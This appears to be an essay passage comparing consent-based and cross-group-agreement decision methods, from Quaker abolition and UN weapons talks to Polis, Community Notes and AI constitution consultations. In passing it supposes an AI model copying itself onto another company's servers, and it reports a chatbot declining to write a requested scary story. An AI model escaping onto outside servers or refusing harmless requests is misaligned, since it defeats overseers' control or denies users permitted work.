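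The IETF's methods may not carry over well to a public consultation. Engineers can build a protocol and see whether it works, and under the August draft a chair may count working implementations as evidence that a proposal has support. A licensing law cannot be tested in this way. The draft also states that the IETF's legitimacy depends on expertise and on the success of its standards, "rather than representative input", so a chair who overruled a randomly chosen citizen would need some other source of authority. RFC 7282 gives good reasons for listening to lone objectors, but it does not report how often they turned out to be right.

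### The Quakers and slavery

Resnick credits Michael Sheeran's *Beyond Majority Rule*, a study of how the Quakers, a Protestant movement, make decisions, with inspiring part of RFC 7282. In Quaker meetings, a clerk listens for the "sense of the meeting" instead of taking a vote. The clerk records a decision once the members seem united, or once the clerk judges that the remaining doubts should not hold it up.

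In 1688 four men in Germantown, near Philadelphia, signed a protest against slavery based on the golden rule and presented it to their local Quaker meeting. The local meeting found the matter too weighty to decide and passed it to the regional meeting. The regional meeting passed it to the Yearly Meeting, the highest Quaker body in the area, which declined to give a judgment because the question also concerned many other places.

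Abolition was then unpopular and drastic among the Quakers who had to decide on it, but it is about as clear a case of a morally correct option as history offers. The argument for it rested on a premise that slaveholding Quakers professed every week. The case is therefore close to a test of whether deciding by consent filters out correct but unpopular options. Abolition disappeared as an option without any recorded veto, as each meeting found a reason not to decide.

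| Year | What the Yearly Meeting did |
|---|---|
| 1688 | Declined to judge the Germantown protest |
| 1696 | Advised members not to encourage the import of more enslaved people |
| 1754 | Published a warning against buying and keeping enslaved people |
| 1758 | Excluded members who bought or sold people from its business, and sent visitors to persuade slaveholders to free those they held |
| 1776 | Directed local meetings to disown members who refused to free the people they held |

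For much of this period Quakers disowned abolitionists, which meant ending their membership. Benjamin Lay had seen slavery in Barbados before he came to Pennsylvania. In 1737 he published, without the approval Quaker authors needed, a book that called slaveholding Quakers apostates. The next year he brought a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of red juice to the Yearly Meeting, ran a sword through it and spattered the people nearby. Quakers disowned him that year. They had complaints about his conduct apart from his view of slavery, but a community that prizes unity finds it easy to treat a persistent dissenter as a disciplinary problem.

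Lay lived to hear of the 1758 decision. John Woolman, a tailor from New Jersey, had done much to bring it about by visiting slaveholders and reasoning with them privately. Woolman wrote in his journal that nobody at the meeting openly defended slaveholding in general. Some members feared that strong measures would make many Quakers uneasy, and advised patience. They were in effect asking to keep the status quo for longer, and the people they enslaved had no chance to refuse.

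Eighty-eight years passed between the protest and the ban. The decision rule is unlikely to explain the whole delay, because a majority vote in 1688 would almost certainly have failed too. Jean Soderlund's history *Quakers and Slavery* finds that many of the Yearly Meeting's early leaders owned slaves, and that few did by the late 1750s. The rule may have added some years toward the end, when opponents of slavery were numerous but the meeting still waited for unity. It is impossible to say how many without knowing how a vote would have gone.

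Most legislatures took longer. Vermont's constitution prohibited adult slavery in 1777, and Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780. Britain's Parliament did not vote to end slavery in most of the empire until 1833, and the United States abolished it in 1865. The comparison is somewhat unfair to legislatures, because the Quakers were making a rule for their own members, who could leave if they could not accept it, while a legislature has to bind people who object and stay.

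The ban also passed without every slaveholder's acceptance. The clerk could record a decision even when some members were reluctant, and after 1776 members who still refused to free people lost their place in the meeting. A strict consent rule, with a veto for everyone, might have delayed the ban further. Under the Quaker method, the same body met every year, so abolitionists could raise the matter again as some of their opponents died or changed their minds. A small group of citizens that meets for one afternoon in effect decides only once, and its decision reflects opinion at that time.

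### Town meetings and expert committees

A persistent minority in a large religious society can look for allies elsewhere, but people in a small organisation have to go on working beside those they disagree with. In *Beyond Adversary Democracy* (1980), the political scientist Jane Mansbridge studied two such groups. A town meeting in rural Vermont could settle questions by majority vote, while the staff of a city crisis centre decided by consensus.

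Mansbridge found that people in both places avoided open conflict. Some residents of the town kept quiet because they feared looking foolish or making enemies of their neighbours, and poorer and less educated people participated less. The crisis centre was committed to equality and came closer to it, but some members still had more influence than others. The townspeople felt pressure to conform even though they decided by majority vote, which suggests that having to speak in front of people one knows is part of the problem, whatever level of agreement a decision requires.

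Mansbridge's main conclusion is that face-to-face discussion and consensus work well when members want the same thing, since the others usually learn something useful from an objection. When their interests conflict, consensus can hide the conflict or leave the group stuck, and a secret ballot protects the weaker side better. In a discussion of AI licensing, all ten members want to avoid an AI-assisted epidemic, but only one stands to lose a software business. On her account, the group might look for consensus on which disasters to prevent and then vote by secret ballot on who should bear the cost.

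Philippe Urfalino, who, as noted earlier, sees silence as an ambiguous form of consent, calls this procedure decision by non-opposition. Somebody states a proposal, nobody opposes it, and the group treats it as decided without counting opinions. His analysis draws partly on expert committees that assess medicines, where all members have the same right to speak but everyone accepts that those who know more about the drug will have more influence.

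An unpopular option may be more likely to pass in such a committee than in a voting body. For example, one member of a panel on AI might have run an aviation authority's accident-reporting system and propose a similar one for AI. The other members might never have thought about it and would not vote for it unprompted, but they let it pass because they trust that member's experience. The same deference lets through an expert's mistakes, and it depends on people knowing who the expert is. Ten strangers at a public consultation mostly do not know, and may defer to whoever sounds confident.

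### Sociocracy and trial periods

Sociocracy is meant to make objections depend less on confidence and status. It also has Quaker roots. Kees Boeke, a Dutch educator and Quaker, ran a school in which pupils and staff made decisions together. Gerard Endenburg, a former pupil, began adapting the idea around 1970 to run his family's electrical company. Members of a sociocratic firm decide on policy in "circles" of people who work together, and each circle has a stated aim.

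As at the bakery co-operative, an objector has to appeal to that aim but does not need to prove the harm, and the circle treats the objection as information about the proposal. It can change the proposal, add a way to measure whether the feared harm is happening, or adopt it for a shorter time. Practitioners often describe the test as whether a proposal is "good enough for now" and "safe enough to try".

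Trial periods give objectors a reason to accept something they doubt. The owner of the software firm might not be able to live with a permanent licensing law, but might accept a two-year scheme under which officials count how many small firms leave the market. The trial would also produce evidence that discussion could not. If it lowered the share of people who could not live with licensing from 10% to 5%, the chance that a table of ten would pass it would rise from 35% to 60%.

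If the licence lapses at the end of the trial unless everyone consents to renew it, one objector can end a policy that is working. If it continues until everyone consents to repeal it, a single supporter can keep it in place, so anyone who expects this arrangement has good reason to object at the start. The group needs to settle what happens when the trial ends before it begins, perhaps by agreeing on the results that would count as success.

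Trials also suit some AI policies much better than others. A government can adopt a reporting form for a year and then drop it, but it cannot openly release a powerful model's weights on trial, because people who have downloaded them will keep them. A rule that makes trials easy to adopt will favour reversible options, which is a sensible bias if mistakes are dangerous. It does little to help a correct option that works only if people expect it to last, such as a long-term agreement between countries to limit the size of AI models.

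The evidence on how well sociocratic organisations decide is thin. It consists mostly of case studies and members' accounts, many by people who teach the method or advise firms on it. John Buck and Sharon Villines tell the best-known story in *We the People*, their book promoting sociocracy. In the 1970s Endenburg's company lost a large part of its work when a shipyard closed, and managers planned to dismiss employees. A worker suggested that idle employees look for new customers instead. The circles agreed, and the company avoided most of the dismissals.

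In that case, a firm using consent adopted an idea that management had not considered. But any firm where managers listen to their employees might have done the same, and a firm that ruined itself by waiting for consent would be unlikely to appear in a book recommending the method. In 2004 Georges Romme, who has studied sociocratic firms in the Netherlands, published a computer simulation of unanimity in organisations. A simulation can show what follows from assumptions about how people object and respond, but not how real firms fared. To find that out, researchers would need to follow similar organisations with and without the method, including those that tried it and gave it up.

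### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments negotiating over weapons have much less in common than the members of a sociocratic firm, who share an aim and owe each other reasons. Under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states, governments have spent more than ten years discussing weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Diplomats call the CCW's decision rule consensus, but it is a consent rule, because a decision passes only if no member formally objects.

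The convention's members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Beforehand, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the members start negotiating binding rules. During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). If all 98 are members of the convention, they make up about 77% of it, and the proposal would have comfortably passed a two-thirds vote but narrowly missed an 80% threshold.

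Votes elsewhere at the UN have been more lopsided. The vote on the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) was 164 states in favour, 6 against and 7 abstaining. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for another resolution on 29 October 2026. But a state can vote for such a resolution without wanting a treaty, so the count of 98 is a better guide to support for one.

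*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) tracks the proposal's wording through the week. The proposal did not fail in a single vote.

| Stage | What the text would have states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" either a protocol or an "instrument" |
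| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected even to the word "negotiate". Løvold's account is not neutral, because Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. But other reports agree on the result. A group of government experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and the member states will decide only afterward whether it should be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes this as a softened agreement to extend discussions by two years.

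The conference officially reached consensus, so someone who read only its final document might not realise that most governments had wanted something stronger. Citizens' groups can lose an option in the same way, by rewording it until nobody objects. A record of successive drafts, like the one Løvold pieced together, is much better evidence of what the rule removed than the final document is.

The outcome still had some value. Under the previous mandate, quoted in CCW (2025), the experts were to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". They are now to draft the instrument itself. According to a UN transcript, the expert group adopted its report on those elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work, although Løvold calls that report heavily watered down too. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the result a "significant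 step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had made an immediate mandate for a treaty impossible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of one.

Whether binding rules are the correct option is a separate question. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing humanitarian law sufficient. Supporters of a treaty reply that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Delay also has a downside that the consent rule makes no allowance for. According to activists cited by ABC News, armed drones that can strike targets independently are already used in a few conflicts, and governments may find it harder to ban a weapon once many armies rely on it.

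In any case, binding rules were a popular option, so the talks are not evidence about options that few people favour.

### How a state's veto differs from a citizen's

State vetoes are harsher than the vetoes of randomly chosen citizens, partly because every member of the convention is in the room, so any determined objector is always present. If organisers instead drew ten of the 128 states at random, and only Russia and the United States could not live with negotiations, about 85% of such groups would include neither and could pass the proposal.

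The objectors at Geneva were also among the states that the rules would most constrain. In Taiwan, by contrast, the platforms that could have been penalised did not take part in the small-group discussions. Organisers of public consultations on AI sometimes want to include industry so that all sides take part, but if decisions require consent, including the regulated companies gives them a veto over their own regulation.

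Diplomats are also less free than citizens to change their minds. Løvold reports that delegates in the hallways said the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. A delegate without that authority cannot agree, however good the argument. A citizen at a table of ten speaks only for themselves, so they can accept an exemption for small firms on the spot.

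A state's consent can matter more than a citizen's. If a small group of citizens overrules its one objector, its recommendation loses little practical value, because a government will decide what to do with it anyway. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia and the United States would leave out two of the countries developing them, so the states in the majority had a reason besides the voting rule to make concessions.

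States that lose under consensus can also leave and negotiate elsewhere, which Løvold thinks supporters of a treaty will now have to do. In the 1990s, when talks under the same convention failed to produce a ban on anti-personnel landmines, a group of governments led by Canada negotiated one outside it. Most of the world's states joined, but Russia and the United States did not. Participants in a consultation have no comparable option unless the organisers let them write a minority report.

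### Reasons, appeals, trials and second chances

These organisations use similar rules but very different safeguards. The last row of the table describes a public consultation that uses the consent rule for a day, without any safeguards.

| Body | Must objectors give reasons? | Can anyone appeal? | Does it use trials? | Can a blocked option return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Yes, and the chair judges them | Yes | Not as such, but working code counts | Yes, and a settled question reopens only on new information |
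| Quaker meeting | By custom, and the clerk weighs them | Local meetings could refer matters upward | No | Yes, at any later meeting |
| Sociocratic firm | Yes, in terms of the circle's aim | In some firms, to a higher circle | Yes | Yes, often on a set date |
| Weapons talks under the CCW | No | No | No | Yes, at later meetings |
| One-day consultation | Usually not | No | No | Rarely |

A duty to give reasons helps a correct proposal only when the objections to it are bad. If the owner of the software firm objects out of dislike for regulation, the other nine can ask what harm a licence would do, and the owner may have no answer. If the owner is right that licences would hurt small firms, the duty alone does not help, and the group needs someone with the power to rule that the objection is outweighed. The duty also favours people who can state their reasons easily, so a worker with a sound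 but vague worry about an AI system may lose a veto that a lawyer would keep.

An appeal guards against a chair who gets that judgment wrong, but it takes time and requires a second body that people trust, which the IETF has and most consultations lack. A simpler substitute would be to publish each blocked proposal with the objection that stopped it and let a second group consider both. The second group would have no stake in defending the first group's decision and might find an amendment that the first group missed.

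Being able to reopen a question probably matters most for options that are unpopular at first. If a dozen new tables in turn considered the licence that 25% of people could not live with, it would have about an even chance of passing at least once, even if nobody changed their mind. A bad proposal with the same share of objectors would have the same chance, which is a reason for the IETF to reopen a settled question only when someone brings new information.

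That condition would not have stopped the Quakers from reconsidering slavery when they did, since members kept bringing testimony from people who had seen it. But a strict chair in 1758 could have refused to reopen the question because the golden rule was not new. In AI governance, new information arrives much faster. Participants who blocked an emergency shutdown procedure because no model had ever copied itself onto another company's servers would have a clear reason to reconsider as soon as one did. By then the procedure might come too late, so the organisers would do better to set a date for a second discussion in advance than to wait for the event.

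## Software that selects statements by cross-group agreement

An online consultation can have thousands of participants, too many for a facilitator to ask each one what they could not live with. Some organisers instead let people vote on short statements and use software to find those that do well among people who usually disagree. Like consent, this rule, called cross-group agreement, lets a minority block a statement most people like. But it can also remove a statement that one group is indifferent to, which a consent rule would pass.

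### How Polis scores a statement

Polis is the open-source program that Austria's climate council used for its online consultation. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements from the organisers and from one another. They can add their own statements but cannot reply to other people's.

The program places people with similar votes close together on a two-dimensional map, then divides the map into clusters. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* describes these clusters as sets of participants who tend to agree with each other. The program does not use age or party membership to form them.

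For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a random member would agree with a statement, which is roughly the group's "agree" votes divided by all its votes on that statement. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, it can help to add 1 to the "agree" votes and 2 to the total, so that a statement with no votes starts at one half. A statement with eight votes, all in favour, then gets 9/10 instead of 1. Polis multiplies the groups' estimates to get the statement's score.

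Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants and the other 20%.

| | Approval in the larger group | Approval in the smaller group | Approval overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Statement B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

Statement B wins although fewer people approve of it. Multiplying the two figures gives the smaller group as much influence as the larger one, which is meant to prevent a tyranny of the majority.

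A minority gets this protection only if its members vote alike on many statements. Suppose 90% of participants support a licence for training large AI models and 10% oppose it. The licence scores 0.81 if the opponents are spread evenly across both groups, but 0.50 if they are all in the smaller group and make up half of it. The grouping would make no difference at a randomly filled table using the consent rule.

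Polis also has no button for "I cannot live with this", so a mild disagreement counts as much as a fierce one. A "pass" lowers the score too, because it adds to the total number of votes. *Computing Consensus* (2026), a study of the organisation behind Polis, argues that technologists who claim AI can save democracy are also producing a particular idea of what democracy is. The score reflects one such idea, that a good proposal is one every camp actively likes.

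### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used Polis to ask roughly 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* explains that the rules would form a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. During training, a second model judges which of two responses better fits a principle.

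Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person. Moderators from the Collective Intelligence Project cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and offensive remarks. They also removed statements they considered irrelevant or technically infeasible, including one that would have kept people with a criminal record from using AI. That statement concerned who may use the technology, not how a chatbot should behave. For the same reason, the moderators would probably have removed a proposal to license the training of large models.

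*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers chose among the remaining statements. Polis had found two opinion groups. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, then merged similar ones into 75 principles. The resulting cut-off was a score of 0.723, which required about 85% approval in both groups, or at least 72% in one if the other was unanimous. The median score was 0.70, so more than half of the statements fell short.

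The researchers based the cut-off on the length of a company document, not on a view about how much agreement is enough. They wanted the two constitutions to be similar so that they could compare the resulting models, and they acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point.

Some statements failed because few people in either group liked them, including "AI should not give advice" and "AI should be an ordained minister". Majority rule would have rejected these too. Others failed because the groups disagreed. Huang and colleagues give the example of two opposed statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Both were among the 21 statements the organisers wrote to start the voting.

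No sensible constitution could have included both, but this one did include milder versions of each. One principle favours responses that encourage the common good, and another favours responses that respect human autonomy. The process dropped any instruction about which should take priority when they conflict, and Huang and colleagues note that this left such trade-offs to the model. A consultation on AI governance could easily produce the same gap. Participants might approve of both "protect the public" and "support small firms" while rejecting every statement about what to do when a licence requirement protects the public but harms small firms.

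Wide approval did not always produce a good rule either. One of the 75 principles favours the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's constitution declined, while the model trained on Anthropic's wrote one. Participants had voted without discussion and without seeing how a principle might change a chatbot's answers. If they had discussed this principle in a group of ten, someone might have pointed out that it could stop a chatbot from writing scary stories for people who want them.

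In other tests, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories and was about as good at mathematics and language. So selecting principles by cross-group agreement did not make the model worse overall. Nobody trained a model on the rejected statements, so it is unknown whether any of them would have made it better.

The cut-off looks severe when applied to AI policies. The table below uses the support figures from the American polls and, for the accident-reporting form, the invented figures from the voting model. It assumes two equal-sized groups with the same level of support. Any difference between the groups would lower the score.

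| Option | Support | Cross-group score | Reaches 0.723? | Chance of passing a table of ten by consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must publish safety-test results | 89% | 0.79 | Yes | 75% |
| Federal government may block a risky release | 80% | 0.64 | No | 54% |
| Ban on superintelligence and a pause | 68% | 0.46 | No | 18% to 50% |
| Federal government stops states from regulating AI | 31% | 0.10 | No | 7% |
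| Standard form for reporting AI accidents | 10% | 0.01 | No | 60% |

The consent rule and cross-group agreement differ most on the accident form, which cross-group agreement ranks last because hardly anyone has asked for it. Polis scores are therefore not a good substitute for a consent rule when organisers want to find neglected but harmless ideas.

### Accurate notes that X never displayed

Anthropic's experiment could not measure how often cross-group agreement rejects correct principles for a chatbot, because there is no established set of correct principles to compare against. Fact-checks allow a better test because their accuracy can be checked. On the social network X, users can write Community Notes to correct misleading posts, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

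X estimates each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings and models a rating roughly as follows:

rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's own score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

If one side finds a note helpful and the other does not, the last term accounts for most of the pattern in its ratings, and the note's own score stays low. X generally displays a note when that score reaches about 0.4.

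Notes that pass are usually accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. Allen and colleagues (2024, JAMA) checked 205 displayed notes on the subject and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate.

Many accurate notes are never displayed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election. Its report, *Toxic X users sabotage Community Notes* (2024), found that for 74% of them, users had proposed accurate notes that X never displayed. According to Social Media Today, most of the uncorrected claims were that the 2020 election had been stolen, which many Republicans believe. The group decided for itself which notes were accurate, and the 74% is a share of the posts it selected, so it doesn't show how often accurate notes fail in general.

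Some notes also fail simply because too few people rate them. The researcher Renée DiResta describes a different case in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. Posts claimed that one candidate had received none of 24,000 votes, and one of them had 4.6 million views. People and AI programs submitted more than 50 notes pointing out that this was false. The notes had enough ratings, but none won over raters from both sides.

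Critics often cite a more dramatic figure, the share of all notes that never appear. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* reports that 10.9% of about 2.2 million notes are visible, and *'Stuck in limbo'* (2025) reports that more than 90% of 1.76 million notes were never published. These figures are weak evidence of how often correct notes are hidden, because some hidden notes are wrong and a post needs only one good correction. If X had displayed one of the 50 notes on the Los Angeles claim, the system would have worked even though 98% of the notes stayed hidden.

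Delaying a note can matter as much as rejecting it. Fortune (2025) reports that the average time before a note appeared fell from more than 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025, which is still too slow for a rumour that spreads within hours.

Requiring cross-group agreement thus seems to lead to the same kind of error as requiring unanimity in the voting model: it rarely accepts something wrong but often rejects something right. An accurate note is most likely to fail when one side has a political reason to deny what it says. Opinion on AI does not yet divide Americans so clearly by party, since most Republicans supported the proposed pause and ban. If one party came to regard evidence of dangerous AI behaviour as the other's propaganda, a statement based on that evidence could fail even if it were true.

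### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

OpenAI consulted the public in 2025 without using cross-group agreement, and did much of the filtering itself. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot. For each request, they ranked four possible responses and explained their choice. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares these rankings with the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. Participants did not read the Model Spec. An AI model ranked the same responses according to it, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. They differed mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

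Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. One change OpenAI adopted, quoted in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), clarifies that models may write political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, politician or party, as long as the content does not manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics.

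LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports that OpenAI declined two other proposals. Many participants wanted models to tailor political content more closely to readers, but OpenAI feared this would allow large-scale political targeting of individuals. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had done more research and product work.

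So participants did not filter out either option. The company may have been right about tailored political content, because people who judge one response at a time cannot see what would happen if a campaign sent a different message to each of ten million voters. In October, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that OpenAI would allow erotica after all, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company was "not the elected moral police of the world". Someone who read only the list of amendments adopted in August would have thought the erotica option had been rejected for good.

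In January 2026, OpenAI published a follow-up that used the same participants' answers. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains the criteria by which people had judged the responses, such as "give arguments on both sides". Participants had rated ready-made criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The full version keeps about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, including many that conflict. The core version keeps up to four per request that have high average ratings and are compatible with one another.

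For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes one criterion that the model should give relevant Islamic context and another that it should avoid religious commentary unless the user wants it. The core version includes neither. Its criteria are a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. As with Anthropic's opposed pair, the summary omits the point of conflict. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects participants' dominant views.

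A criterion that a participant added had another disadvantage. Nobody else saw or rated it, so a good idea that only one person had thought of could not win supporters. It still had some influence in the full version, where a criterion's weight grows with the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with sixteen raters therefore had twice the weight of a criterion with one.

The two versions predicted the crowd's rankings of new responses almost equally well, matching about three-quarters of its pairwise preferences. But this test could miss the loss of valuable criteria held by a small minority, because it compared each version with the crowd's average ranking, which those criteria would barely affect.

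### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher, writes new statements for a group instead of selecting from existing ones. It works in four steps:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the program combines these predictions as if they were votes in an election.
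4. Members criticise the winning draft, and the program repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator with more than 5,000 people in the UK, mainly in small groups. According to *Agora* (2026), participants often preferred its statements to those of human mediators because they seemed clearer, more informative and more impartial. They chose the AI's statement about 56% of the time, a fairly small margin over the human mediators.

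The researchers also tested whether the machine just repeated the majority's opinion. They converted the opinions, critiques and statements into numbers that represent their meaning, then estimated how much each side had contributed to the statements. Majorities and minorities influenced the first drafts roughly in proportion to their size, but minorities had more than their proportional share of influence on the drafts revised after the critiques. In a group that split four to one, for example, the dissenter would have contributed more than a fifth of the revision.

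A text can give an objection extra weight without giving it extra influence on the policy. Suppose nine people favour the AI licence and the owner of a small software firm objects. The machine might write that the group supports licensing but recognises the risk to small firms. Half of the sentence is about the owner's worry, but the policy is still the one the nine wanted. If the machine instead added an exemption for small firms, the owner would have changed the proposal. Measuring similarity of meaning does not reliably distinguish these two outcomes.

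The critiques give a dissenter some protection because they go to the machine and not to the rest of the group. They may also reveal a fact that nobody else knows. But the political questions had no known answers, so the experiment measured whether people endorsed the statements, not whether the statements were right.

### Minority views in AI summaries

When a consultation collects thousands of comments, organisers often want a summary rather than a statement that everyone has had a chance to criticise. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how well 18 language models write such summaries. They collected 3,000 written opinions on ten questions and had 4,500 other people judge sample summaries. They then used these judgments to train a model that scores, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion.

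Researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. On tariffs, every model represented self-described minority views less well than other views, by up to 0.08 points. On how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. These differences are small, but the overall scores of the best and worst models in the main test were only about 0.07 apart.

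People sometimes misjudge whether their opinion is unusual. One person who claimed a minority opinion wrote only that more data was needed on tariffs, which is a fairly common view. So Zhu and colleagues also used software to find comments with unusual content, such as one suggesting that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Most models represented these less well too, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on average. When the researchers picked comments at random instead, the gap almost disappeared, so the size of the minority groups does not explain the gap.

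The scoring model's ratings correlate only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48), and newer models have since overtaken those that wrote the summaries. Zhu and colleagues tested whether the order of the comments affects the summaries and found no meaningful effect, although *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites their study as evidence that order matters.

Even a small bias matters if it affects the only version officials read. The same risk arises when a model merges proposals, as one did in Tang's account of the Taiwan assembly. Publishing the original proposals beside the summary would let readers check the summary for bias.

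### Selecting several statements instead of one

Generative social choice is designed to preserve minority views by producing a short list of statements that represents people in proportion to their numbers. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Generative Social Choice*. They use a language model to write a statement that a given set of people would like and to predict how much any participant would like a given statement.

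Suppose 100 people take part and the list has room for five statements, so each statement should represent 20 people. The method scores each candidate statement by taking the 20 participants who would rate it most highly and using the lowest rating among them. It adds the statement with the highest score to the list, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search among the remaining 80. If the language model does both jobs accurately, no 20 people who share a strong view can all end up with statements they like less than one they could have agreed on.

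In a trial on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, researchers produced five statements and showed them to 100 US residents. Ninety-three said one of the statements represented them "mostly" or "perfectly".

Suppose that 60 of the 100 participants favour AI licensing, 20 favour voluntary testing and 20 want to ban models larger than today's. Anthropic's cut-off would probably exclude all three options, as would most tables deciding by consent. A list of five statements could include three versions of licensing, one statement for voluntary testing and one for the ban. A minister would see the ban in its supporters' own terms and could tell roughly how many people support it.

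Very small minorities would still be left out. A view held by 5% of participants is guaranteed a place only if the list has 20 statements, which is too long for a summary. Supporters of the accident form also probably care more about other things. If a statement about licensing satisfies them, the method would not need to add one about the form.

The method also helps much less when a government needs a single rule. A list can include both a licence and voluntary testing, but a company that wants to train a large model either needs a licence or does not. When only one statement can be chosen, it has to represent all 100 people, so the method picks the statement that the least satisfied of them likes most. This is close to choosing what everyone can tolerate. To avoid giving one person so much influence, a government has to use another rule for the final choice, such as a majority vote on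 the options in the list.
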